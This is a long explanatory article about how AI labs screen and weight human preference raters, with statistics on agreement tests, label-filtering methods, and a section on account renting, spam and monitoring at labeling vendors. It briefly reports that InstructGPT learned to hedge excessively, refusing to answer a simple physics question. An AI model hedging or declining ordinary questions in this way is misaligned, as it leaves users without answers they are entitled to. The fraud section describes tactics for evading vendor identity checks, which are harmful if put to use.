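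The appendix figures may reflect two different problems. Careless raters make random mistakes, so they should match a careful researcher more often than they match each other. This happened on the story task, where raters matched the researchers 44% of the time and one another 38%. On Reddit summaries, raters matched one another more often than they matched the researchers, as one would expect if many raters shared a standard the researchers did not hold, such as checking for copied sentences. However, the margins of error are about two points for the raters and five for the researchers, so this reversal could be chance.

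### What OpenAI changed in 2020

For OpenAI's next summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues gave new raters paid training comparisons and kept those who met a minimum for speed and for agreement with the researchers. They did not publish the minimum. They continued to measure each rater's agreement during the project and fired the lowest performers.

The raters who remained agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Both figures cover only summaries written by one small model, because the researchers had labeled the most of those, and exclude comparisons where someone had no preference. Across the whole training set, the raters agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, ranging from roughly 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

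The 2019 raters chose among four responses and the 2020 raters between two, so the raw agreement rates aren't comparable. Correcting for chance, assuming that guesses would be spread evenly, gives a fairer comparison. On Reddit summaries, the researchers' corrected agreement with one another was about 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Their agreement with the raters rose from about 0.17 to between 0.46 and 0.54, so by 2020 the raters agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

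The raters' taste had apparently changed too. In 2019, they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a person's summary of it 97% of the time. In 2020, summaries of Reddit posts that simply copied the text did poorly. On news articles, however, the 2020 raters still preferred the first three sentences to the summaries supplied with the dataset, and when the researchers checked by hand, they generally agreed. So some of the 2019 choices that looked like bad judgment may have been fair, because the summaries were poor.

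OpenAI changed many things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the screen. It collected labels in large batches, trained the raters and talked with them regularly, built its own labeling website, and hired through Upwork and a second labeling service as well as Scale. It also filtered the Reddit posts more strictly. No group of raters got the same training without the agreement threshold. And since OpenAI kept people partly because they agreed with the researchers, some of the 77% agreement came from that selection.

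The researchers' judgment also affected which version of the reward model OpenAI kept. Raters marked how confident they were in each choice, and OpenAI set a confidence threshold for each rater above which their choices would match the researchers' 80% of the time on average. It compared the versions using only choices above these thresholds.

### What InstructGPT's held-out raters show

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's held-out raters from the same vendors as the screened raters but did not give them the screening test. The held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened raters. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

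The unscreened raters' higher agreement with each other does not show that the screen made raters worse, because OpenAI's test measured agreement with researchers, not agreement among raters. Suppose two raters each match the researchers on 75% of two-way comparisons. If they disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, they always agree with each other. If they never disagree with the researchers on the same comparison, they agree with each other only half the time. If their disagreements with the researchers are unrelated, they agree with each other on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of comparisons. The unscreened raters' 77.3% is therefore compatible with either a high or a low rate of agreement with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues do not report that rate, which would show whether the test had picked out people who judged as the researchers did.

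The unscreened raters may have agreed more because their comparisons were easier. Most of the training comparisons came from OpenAI's early supervised models, so the responses were often similar in quality, while comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 in an evaluation gives raters clearer choices. In the summarization project, agreement varied by 20 points depending on the difficulty of the comparison and the skill of the rater. OpenAI had also chosen the screened raters partly for their familiarity with different groups, which might lead them to judge sensitive responses differently from one another. Or the unscreened raters may have relied more on a shared rule of thumb, such as picking the longer answer. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

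The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, which is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. It is weaker evidence about the screen, because the gap between the models was so wide that almost any attentive reader would probably have had the same preference. OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. Measuring the screen's effect would require training one assistant on labels from screened raters and another on labels from unscreened raters, then having a new group of people compare the two.

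OpenAI's other check, the five-group test of its reward models, provides even less evidence about the screen's effect. The models' accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6% on the left-out raters, but everyone in all five groups had passed the same screening test.

A more informative test would have measured how well a reward model trained on the screened raters' labels predicted the held-out raters' choices. Accuracy close to 70% on comparable material would suggest that the screen made little difference to what the model learned. Much lower accuracy would suggest that the screened raters had preferences that other people from the same vendors did not share. OpenAI had both the model and the raters but did not report this test.

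### The case for screening

The strongest reason to screen for agreement is that researchers cannot write down everything they want. In the 2019 project, raters on the story tasks learned from about 50 comparisons the researchers had labeled, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the written instructions "do not completely define the task". In the 2020 instructions, the researchers listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, gave no fixed rule for trading one against another, and told raters they would learn this through practice.

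InstructGPT's instructions for its final evaluations were more explicit. Raters had to choose the more truthful and harmless response unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. Under this rule, raters should choose the accurate answer to the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets. But if the far more useful of two travel itineraries gets a museum's opening hours wrong, the right choice depends on whether OpenAI would consider that a slight error. Raters can learn how OpenAI judges such cases from examples, and a test on new examples shows whether they have.

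Researchers can also change their minds. While collecting InstructGPT's training labels, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Raters who insisted on their own ranking of the three would have gone against the instructions in at least one stage.

Coyne calls this role "extension" because raters extend the researchers' judgment to cases the researchers have no time to decide. If that is the job, a choice the researchers would reject is a mistake, and it makes sense to hire people who rarely make such mistakes.

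Screening matters more when each comparison gets only one label, as most did in both OpenAI projects. In the summarization project, taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But voting triples the cost of labeling and doesn't correct a preference that most raters share. Screening can exclude people with such a preference before they label anything, if the test includes comparisons that reveal it. A test in 2019, for example, would have needed some summaries that were accurate only because they were copied.

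### What agreement leaves out

A candidate can match the researchers by being right, by making the same mistakes or by having the same taste, and the score does not show which. If the researchers, who are not doctors, mistake the confident ibuprofen answer for the better one and put it in the answer key, a pharmacist who picks the accurate answer loses a point and a candidate who makes the same mistake gains one. One bad item would rarely decide who gets hired, but researchers who are often wrong about medicine would end up with raters who are wrong about it too.

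The researchers also need to agree on the answer key. In the summarization project, they agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed. An answer key made by one researcher therefore reflects a good deal of that person's taste. Discussing the items first is an easy way to improve the key, although it can also lead the researchers to adopt the view of whoever argues best.

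Coyne argues that InstructGPT's screening criteria partly conflicted. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which suggests that it wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. But it also scored their flagging against the researchers' labels. A candidate from Manila who recognized a Tagalog insult the researchers had missed would have looked better on the self-assessment and worse on the flagging test. Coyne considers this a minor inconsistency and grants that researchers may simply want to follow a community's standard, in which case they should choose raters who are good at tracking it. But then the answer key for such items should come from members of that community.

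Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly easy to decide what makes a good summary, but warned that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they recommended involving people from the affected groups in defining good behavior and hiring them as raters. Two years later, several of the same researchers worked on InstructGPT, whose prompts included such tasks, and again used their own labels as the standard. The self-assessment only partly followed their earlier advice.

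Candidates may also pass by guessing what an AI researcher would like. Under Coyne's extension model this is legitimate, since raters are supposed to answer as they think the researchers would. But a guess is often cruder than the researchers' actual judgment. OpenAI told its raters to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the unknown factors. The researchers wanted humility where it was warranted, but the reward model seems to have learned to give hedging higher scores in general.

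That problem arose from the instructions, but an agreement test can miss it. If the more cautious response is the right choice in most test items, a candidate who always picks it will pass. To catch such candidates, the researchers would need to include questions like the pumpkin one, where the better response simply answers the question.

Candidates may also judge differently once the test is over. Scale's hidden benchmarks in 2019 came from the original model, so at first they looked like the real work. As training changed the model's writing, raters could in principle have told the two apart, then judged the benchmarks carefully and rushed everything else.

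Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters less ambiguous questions to rely less on agreement. Instead of choosing the best summary, a rater could describe what is wrong with one. Two people may disagree about which flaw is worst, but they can usually agree that a flaw either of them names is real. A researcher could therefore check whether a rater's criticism was correct without requiring the rater to weigh flaws the same way. Written criticism takes longer to read than a click, and the developer still has to decide which flaws matter most before training a reward model on it.

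### Which other labs documented such a screen

DeepMind published a stricter version in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* in March 2022, the same month as InstructGPT. To train GopherCite, a model that answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation from a web page, the researchers tested paid contractors from a public platform on the task. Those whose preferences matched the researchers' on at least 85% of a quality assurance set became "super raters". DeepMind added to this pool throughout the project, and all the training labels came from it.

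Like Meta's pass mark for Llama 2, the 85% threshold suggests that the set consisted mostly of clear cases. DeepMind used its researchers' preferences both to select raters and to decide when to stop training the reward model. It stopped when the model's predictions were no longer improving on a set of comparisons that the researchers had rated themselves.

GopherCite also shows that such a screen can't correct flaws in the researchers' own standard. DeepMind asked raters whether the quotation supported the answer. The best model gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of one set of factual questions, but it did no better than before on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers explain that a quotation can support a claim that isn't true, for example if it comes from a work of fiction. Raters who agreed perfectly with the researchers would still have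 marked such claims as supported.

A month later, Anthropic published its decision not to filter raters by agreement. In 2023, Meta described an agreement test for Llama 2, but it is unclear whether preference raters took it.

After that, published accounts of rater screening stop, at least for the best-known models. In 2025, Chalkidis followed six model families through GPT-5 and Claude 4. None of the documents for GPT-4, Claude 2 and their successors, or for Llama 3 and 4, describes how the company screened its raters. Nor do the reports on Google's Gemini and Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen models.

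The companies may still be screening raters without reporting it. Chalkidis suggests that they may be protecting trade secrets, have nothing new to report, or rely more on labels produced by AI. The survey also leaves out other developers, including Mistral and DeepSeek. Agreement tests still appear in research outside the main model reports, such as Meta's 2025 project on language quality, which used them to decide who needed more training.

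## How far a screening score can be trusted, and whether dropping raters helps

When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it used a cutoff of about 75% agreement with its researchers. A candidate's test score only estimates how often they would agree with the researchers over months of work. Luck affects the score on a short test, and mistakes in the researchers' own answers distort it however long the test is.

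### Luck on a short test

Suppose a candidate would match the researchers on a share *p* of all comparisons like those in the test. If the matches are independent, the probability of exactly *k* matches on *n* comparisons is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where the first term counts the ways of placing *k* matches among *n* comparisons. A 75% cutoff on 50 comparisons requires 38 matches, so the probability of passing is the sum of *P*(*k*) from 38 to 50. On 200 comparisons, the candidate needs 150 matches.

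| Candidate's true agreement | Passes with 50 comparisons | Passes with 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (should fail) | 32% | 19% |
| 80% (should pass) | 81% | 97% |

The shorter test admits almost a third of the 72% group, who fall just short, and rejects 19% of the candidates who are comfortably good enough. The longer test rarely rejects a good candidate but still admits 19% of the 72% group, because scores on 200 comparisons commonly vary by about three points through chance. Letting a 72% candidate take a second test of 50 new comparisons raises the chance of passing at least once from 32% to 54%.

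The highest scorers also tend to do worse on the job than on the screening test, an effect called regression toward the mean. Someone who scores 86% on 50 comparisons is probably good and probably also had some luck, and only the skill carries over. Suppose candidates' true agreement rates average 72% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Luck on 50 comparisons adds a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, so only 38% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between people. The best estimate of the 86% scorer's true rate is then 72 + 0.38 × 14, or about 77%. On a 200-comparison test, the same score would suggest about 82%.

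In this example, the candidates who passed the shorter test would average about 80% on the test and 75% in the work that followed. A manager could easily mistake that drop for carelessness. By the same effect, the lowest scorers will improve on a retest after coaching, even if the coaching taught them nothing.

Checks on raters who are already working face the same problem. *How Humans Help LLMs*, which treats rater effort as a moral-hazard problem, calculates how many labels an expert must check to distinguish a rater who judges every comparison carefully from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference datasets, the expert had to check 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to distinguish them with a reasonable error rate, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people would prefer each response. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner.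 For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean reviewing several hundred of them. A company that could pay for that much review could have the experts do the labeling instead, but their labels would need checking too.

### Mistakes in the answer key

OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of summary comparisons, so their answers must contain mistakes too. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer, a researcher gives it with probability *a*, a rater gives it with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

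$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Two researchers who are each right with probability *a* agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 73% of the time, *a* is about 0.84, so a rater who was always right would agree with either researcher only about 84% of the time. The 73% has a standard error of four points, so this ceiling could easily be between 81% and 87%.

Under the formula, a 75% cutoff looks demanding. A candidate who matches one of these researchers on 75% of comparisons must be right about 87% of the time, which is more often than the researcher. A second researcher would have only a 38% chance of passing the 50-comparison test.

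OpenAI's summarization project allows a rough check of the formula. Its raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, which implies that each was right about 83% of the time. The formula predicts that one rater will match a researcher on about 72% of comparisons and that the majority choice of three raters will match on 79%. OpenAI measured 72% and 77%. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of voting, as one would expect if raters tend to make mistakes on the same hard comparisons.

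The ceiling is also lower if the researchers' mistakes cluster on the same comparisons. In the extreme case, they all get the same 46% of comparisons right and flip a coin on the other 54%. A perfect rater would then agree with them 73% of the time, the same rate at which they agree with one another, so the test could not distinguish that rater from a researcher. The ceiling is therefore at most 84%.

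If the researchers share a weakness, a candidate with the same weakness can score above the supposed ceiling, and a perfect rater can score below it.

When a comparison has no correct answer, *a* and *b* have no meaning. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two poems. A researcher and a rater who both answer honestly will agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, though neither has made a mistake. Harvey and colleagues separate five sources of bad or conflicting labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. Replacing a rater can reduce error, but it doesn't fix an ambiguous guideline, and on a subjective question it may only replace one honest answer with another.

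### Better tests

The simplest way to raise the ceiling is to have several researchers label each gold item and use the majority choice. If each researcher is right 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 93% of the time with three researchers and 97% with five. The real gain will be smaller because researchers tend to make some of the same mistakes, which is also why voting helped OpenAI's raters a little less than the formula predicts.

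A longer test reduces the effect of luck but takes much more time. To wrongly admit only 5% of candidates whose true rate is 72% and wrongly reject only 5% of those whose true rate is 80%, a developer would need about 300 comparisons and a cutoff of 76%. At three minutes each, that is 15 hours of testing per person. An adaptive test stops as soon as the answers so far are 19 times more likely under one of the two rates than under the other. It would take about 150 comparisons on average for candidates at either rate, and about 240 for someone halfway between.

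Once someone is working, every gold item takes the place of a real one. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Ihler and Steyvers study how many gold items to use when each worker can answer only a limited number of items in total. They consider workers who estimate quantities such as prices, where gold items also show whether a worker tends to guess high or low.

Fifty comparisons are enough if the aim is only to catch people who guess. With a cutoff of 62%, someone clicking at random passes about 6% of the time, and a candidate with a true rate of 73% fails about 3% of the time. A developer can therefore use a short test with a low cutoff to remove guessers, then judge everyone else on gold items hidden in the paid work, which provide more evidence over time.

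Not all test items are equally informative. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out a statistical model called GLAD, which gives each rater an ability *α* and each item an easiness *β*, and puts the chance of a correct answer at

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

Suppose two candidates have abilities of 1 and 2. On an easy item (*β* = 3), the weaker candidate is right 95% of the time and the stronger one 99.8%. On a hard item (*β* = 0.5), they are right 62% and 73% of the time. The weaker candidate is therefore about 19 times as likely as the stronger one to miss the easy item, but only 1.4 times as likely to miss the hard one. A plain percentage score counts the two mistakes equally, even though missing the easy item is much stronger evidence of low ability.

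A developer can also show raters some comparisons twice and check whether they make the same choice. This needs no gold labels and does not penalize unusual taste. In the model used by *How Humans Help LLMs*, a careful rater whose tastes are moderately close to the expert's might match the expert on 75% of comparisons, while one who guesses on a fifth of them would match on 70%. If the careful rater changes their mind 5% of the time, the two raters would repeat their own choices 95% and 86% of the time, which makes them much easier to tell apart.

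Repeated items need to give raters something to judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one rater gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, a user says hello and a chatbot says hello back. The inconsistency probably has more to do with the item than with the rater. Repetition also misses consistent errors, since a rater who always picks the longer response will pass every time.

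### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

If several raters label the same comparisons, a developer can estimate each rater's accuracy without gold labels. Dawid and Skene (1979) worked out how to do this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for patient records where observers disagreed and nobody knew the patient's true response. As Ipeirotis (2011) describes it, the method starts by treating the majority answers as correct, scores each rater against them, recalculates the answers with more weight on the better raters, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

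Here are ten comparisons judged by three raters, grouped by how they voted.

| Comparisons | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | First | First | First | First |
| 4–6 | First | First | Second | First |
| 7–9 | Second | First | Second | Second |
| 10 | First | Second | Second | Second |

Rater A matches the majority on nine of the ten comparisons, and B and C each match it on seven, so the first accuracy estimates are 90%, 70% and 70%.

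The next step is to recalculate the answer to each comparison. On comparison 10, if the first response is better, A was right and the other two were wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If the second is better, the probability is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. Assuming both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the first has a 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049) = 62% chance of being better, even though two of the three raters chose the second. The same calculation gives the majority answer a 98% chance of being right on comparisons 1–3 and a 90% chance on 4–9.

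The last step scores the raters against these probabilities instead of the raw majority. A gets 0.98 for each of the first three comparisons, 0.90 for each of the next six and 0.62 for the last, an average of about 90%. B and C drop to 63%. In the next round, the chance that A was right on comparison 10 rises to 75%.

A gains weight because A matched B on six comparisons and C on six, while B and C matched each other on only four. If the loop keeps running on this table, it gradually moves toward treating A as always right, based on only ten comparisons. Scores from real data can be unreliable for the same reason. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons by Prolific raters. Most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and most of those with extremely low scores had too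 few labels for a stable estimate, so a developer who dropped the lowest scorers would mainly have dropped newcomers.

The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible true answer. In Ipeirotis's example, a worker sorting websites into categories marked nearly everything G, and so labeled 99.9% of the G sites correctly but mislabeled 99.2% of the X sites. If nine sites in ten were G, that worker would be 90% accurate even though their labels were nearly useless. In preference labeling, the separate rates would reveal a rater who nearly always clicks the left-hand response.

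Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but preference raters often don't. If most raters prefer the confident, wrong answer about ibuprofen, the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and lowers the score of the pharmacist who disagreed. Gold labels written by researchers can contain the same mistake, but a developer can ask a pharmacist to check them.

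### What happens when developers drop raters

Stiennon and colleagues tried dropping raters during OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. They report that filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates "did not help", and labels that raters had marked as less certain were less useful than the rest but still worth including. The researchers published no figures for this. They had also already fired their lowest performers, so the raters they tried leaving out were probably not bad.

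A calculation suggests why weak raters can be worth keeping. Suppose a dataset has *N* labels from raters who beat guessing by an average of *E* points, and the developer adds *m* labels from a rater who beats it by *e* points. The total signal is then *NE* + *me*, and the random noise grows with the square root of *N* + *m*. For a small *m*, the ratio of signal to noise improves whenever *e* is more than half of *E*. OpenAI's raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, 23 points better than guessing, so a rater who agreed more than about 62% of the time would still have helped. Its least proficient raters agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. The calculation assumes that comparisons are close enough for every label to be about equally noisy, and that mistakes are random, so it does not apply to a rater who reliably prefers flattery.

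By the same logic, filtering should help more when the data are worse. *WorldPM* (2025) tested this with preference pairs instead of raters, using existing reward models to discard doubtful pairs from Quora and StackExchange. Filtering raised the resulting reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% for the Quora data, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for the StackExchange data.

Filtering with a reward model also risks replacing human choices with the model's mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) examined a procedure that keeps the labels a reward model agrees with and reverses some of the others. For one baseline model, people who checked the results agreed with 69% of the kept labels but only 57% of the reversed ones.

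Cai and Li (2025) tested filtering on 400 simulated users in *Users as Annotators*. Each user made 50 comparisons. When attentive, a user chose as an existing reward model would, and otherwise chose at random. Cai and Li then trained a language model on either all the labels or only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one by one to six points in all four settings. The best cutoff was stricter when more users were careless.

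Their method used responses from two models of different strength, so that attentive users would prefer the stronger model more often. When both responses came from the same model, as is common in preference labeling, the estimates could not separate attentive users from careless ones. In that case, the trained model won 59% of the time with or without the filter, while filtering by each user's true attentiveness would have raised this to 67%. The simulated users also had no individual tastes, so dropping one could not remove a legitimate point of view.

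Two recent experiments with real raters reduced the influence of unreliable ones instead of dropping them. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, trained language models directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Their method, RE-PO, gives each label a weight *w*, the estimated probability that it is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Here *η* is the rater's estimated reliability and *p* is the probability that the language model in training assigns to the rater's choice. If *p* is 0.2, a label from a rater with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.69, while one from a rater with a reliability of 0.6 gets 0.27. Each rater's reliability then becomes the average weight of their labels.

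On MultiPref, this raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers. A Mistral model improved from 28.8% to 31.8%. But the gains may have little to do with knowing who the raters were. On other datasets that did not identify raters, Cao and colleagues treated every label as coming from one imaginary person, and the Mistral model improved by seven points. The method also relies on the language model's own judgment. If that model starts out preferring the reassuring ibuprofen answer, the method will lower its estimate of the pharmacist's reliability. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could have this effect.

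Huang, Zong and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to infer the better response in each comparison, then gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. On MultiPref, this raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the gain depended on the estimates of rater reliability, since the win rate was only 35.8% when they removed those estimates and kept the weighting. Some of the gain may have come from discarding disputed comparisons, because the new method treated 29% of comparisons as ties and left them out, compared with 12% under simple averaging.

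Their second dataset supports that suspicion. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang, Zong and colleagues treated each label's position in the list as a rater. They estimated the reliability of six such "raters", although about 1,000 people had labeled the data, and the length-corrected win rate still rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. The positions may carry some information, as they argue, but they don't correspond to individual people, so a developer couldn't use their scores to decide whom to keep or dismiss.

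Filtering raters can also change what the labels represent. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores among prompts on the same theme by the variation among randomly chosen prompts that the person had rated. The half of the raters with lower ratios, whom they treat as consistent, rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

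According to the paper, dropping the inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. A simulation repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11.

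Prompts on the same theme can differ a great deal in how dangerous they are, so the flipped labels should not be read as corrections. A rater who gives every question about drugs a 90 looks consistent by this measure, while one who gives a question about safe dosage a 10 and a request for synthesis instructions a 95 looks inconsistent. The filter may therefore remove some of the most discerning raters along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. The filtering would probably make the model stricter, and a developer who meant only to remove noise might not notice that the standard had changed.

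## Fraudulent accounts, identity checks and monitoring

A screening score belongs to an account. It describes a rater only if the same person sits behind the account from the qualification test to the last label. People who sell, rent or duplicate accounts break that link, and people who pass a test honestly and then stop reading make the score useless in a different way. (Genuine account holders who hand the work to a chatbot are a separate problem.)

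### Why each kind of fraud pays

| Fraud | Why it pays | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting another person's account | Gives access to better-paid work than the buyer could get under their own name | Tests and interviews that someone else passed |
| Running several accounts | Brings more work and extra attempts at each test | Limits per person, and the use of several raters per comparison |
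| Faking a location | Vendors pay more in some countries and exclude others | Location filters |
| Faking a degree or license | Expert projects pay more | Credential requirements |
| Low-effort spam | Pay per task rewards speed | One-time tests and approval rates |

Spam is the simplest kind of fraud. At 60 cents a comparison, a rater who clicks an answer every ten seconds earns $216 an hour until the vendor notices.

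Multiple accounts do damage beyond the bad labels they produce, because each account gives a weak candidate another chance to pass the qualification test. A candidate with a 32% chance of passing who tries with five accounts, and gets new questions each time, has an 85% chance of getting at least one account through.

The accounts can then outvote honest raters. Suppose three raters judge each comparison and honest raters are right 84% of the time. If one of the three clicks at random, the majority choice is right 84% of the time, down from 93% with three honest raters. If the random clicker controls two of the three accounts and gives the same answer on both, the majority is right only half the time. Dawid and Skene's method makes this worse, because it would count the perfect agreement between the two accounts as evidence that both are reliable.

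A rented account is harder to judge, because the person using it may do careful, skilled work. But the developer is mistaken about whose preferences it bought, and the person who was tested, trained and bound by a confidentiality agreement may never have seen the task.

### The market in accounts

*Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, traces the trade in accounts to differences in pay. Scale AI's Outlier platform pays according to what is customary in each country, so an account registered in Europe or North America is worth more than one registered in India or Kenya. Sellers advertise accounts for Outlier, Prolific and other companies on Facebook and WhatsApp. Some account owners keep their accounts, let someone in a poorer country do the work, and split the pay.

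The reporters first posed as a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the resident's personal details so that he could open an Outlier account in that name, and the reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. The man said he prepared ten false accounts a day. The reporters then tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. They paid $70, then another $30 for an extra the seller said they needed. The seller asked for $50 more and never handed over the account.

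Finally, they posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him 50%, and another sent images as proof that he had worked on an Italian one. On an account paying $35 an hour, a 40% share would give the worker $14 an hour and leave $21 for the owner, who does none of the work.

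AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many of the replies came from Kenya because Remotasks, another Scale platform, had operated extensively there until it shut down in March 2024. According to AFP, Kenyan raters say Remotasks cut them off without paying what it owed them. Its parent company says it closed accounts for breaking its rules and paid for all completed tasks. If the raters are right, some of the demand for foreign accounts comes from experienced people who lost their own accounts.

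The investigation shows that a market exists, but not how many bought accounts are used to produce labels. The sellers had an incentive to exaggerate, and the one sale the reporters attempted was a scam. Business Insider, as quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. After the reporters contacted Meta, which owned 49% of a vendor whose accounts were being sold, the company removed about 40 groups and pieces of content.

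The vendors ban reselling accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud. It did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Some of the checks evidently work, since one of the Kenyan contacts, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out what had given them away.

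### Spam on the "Bulba" program

The most detailed account of spam inside a vendor comes from internal Scale documents that the business magazine Inc. obtained and described in June 2025. They concern "Bulba Experts", a program for training Google's AI that Scale was supposed to staff with specialists. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Inc. found that contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. In the documents, spam meant gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

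Former workers blamed the vetting. A former manager who reviewed submissions told Inc. that clients required degrees for some projects but that nobody checked them. The manager also recalled Scale's allocation team adding 800 spammers to the group at once. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because there were too few people to catch them, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. A former contributor said that Scale "had no authentication at the beginning", according to a passage from Inc. quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025).

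Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. His reply is partly compatible with Inc.'s account, since Scale could have let in large numbers of spammers, paid many of them, and still removed most of what they wrote. The former workers' recollections can't show how much spam reached Google, and neither Scale nor Google has published a figure. Google would probably have noticed gibberish itself, but random choices between two responses are much harder for a client to spot.

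Some of Scale's countermeasures were blunt, with memos calling for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This excludes honest raters who give their real location, but not someone in Nairobi using a Canadian account. It also makes accounts from the permitted countries more valuable to sellers.

### What each defense catches

Vendors usually start with identity documents. Someone who signs up for Outlier supplies a name, address, phone number, photo ID and tax details. Scale also uses Persona, an identity-verification company, to collect selfies or video of the person's face. These checks stop people from inventing a rater but not from renting an account, because the account's owner is real and can pass them. If the resident of Spain had uploaded his ID, Outlier would have seen a genuine document. Repeating the face check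 at unpredictable times is more effective, since the person doing the work then has to find the owner quickly. But repeated face checks are also a large part of what workers object to.

Location and device signals cost little to collect and can reveal one computer running twenty accounts, but they also flag honest people who share a connection. The 10% of Prolific participants who shared a location in Douglas and colleagues' study presumably included many housemates, relatives and students. A vendor looking for duplicates can also compare faces, tax numbers and payment accounts, which honest people are less likely to share.

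Matching answers can link accounts that otherwise look unrelated, but preference labels provide little evidence of such links. Suppose 1,000 honest raters judge the same 20 comparisons, and any two of them agree 73% of the time. The chance that a particular pair matches on all 20 is 0.73²⁰, or about 0.2%, but 1,000 raters form 499,500 pairs, so about 900 pairs would match perfectly by chance. With 50 shared comparisons, the expected number of perfect matches by chance falls to 0.07.

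Even 50 matching answers are weak evidence of fraud if the comparisons are easy. Two honest raters who agree on 95% of items have about an 8% chance of matching on all 50. The items that many raters have in common are often gold items, which researchers tend to choose because they are clear. Two accounts giving the same odd explanation with the same spelling mistake is much better evidence.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice that Scale published in August 2026 about monitoring raters' screens as they work on some Outlier projects. The software takes an image of the rater's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other tabs, notifications and personal material. Scale deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days.

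Screen images can reveal a chatbot window or a shared list of answers. They are less useful against rented accounts. Scale says the tool cannot record the webcam, so it can't show who is at the keyboard, and a competent person using someone else's account would produce much the same images as the owner.
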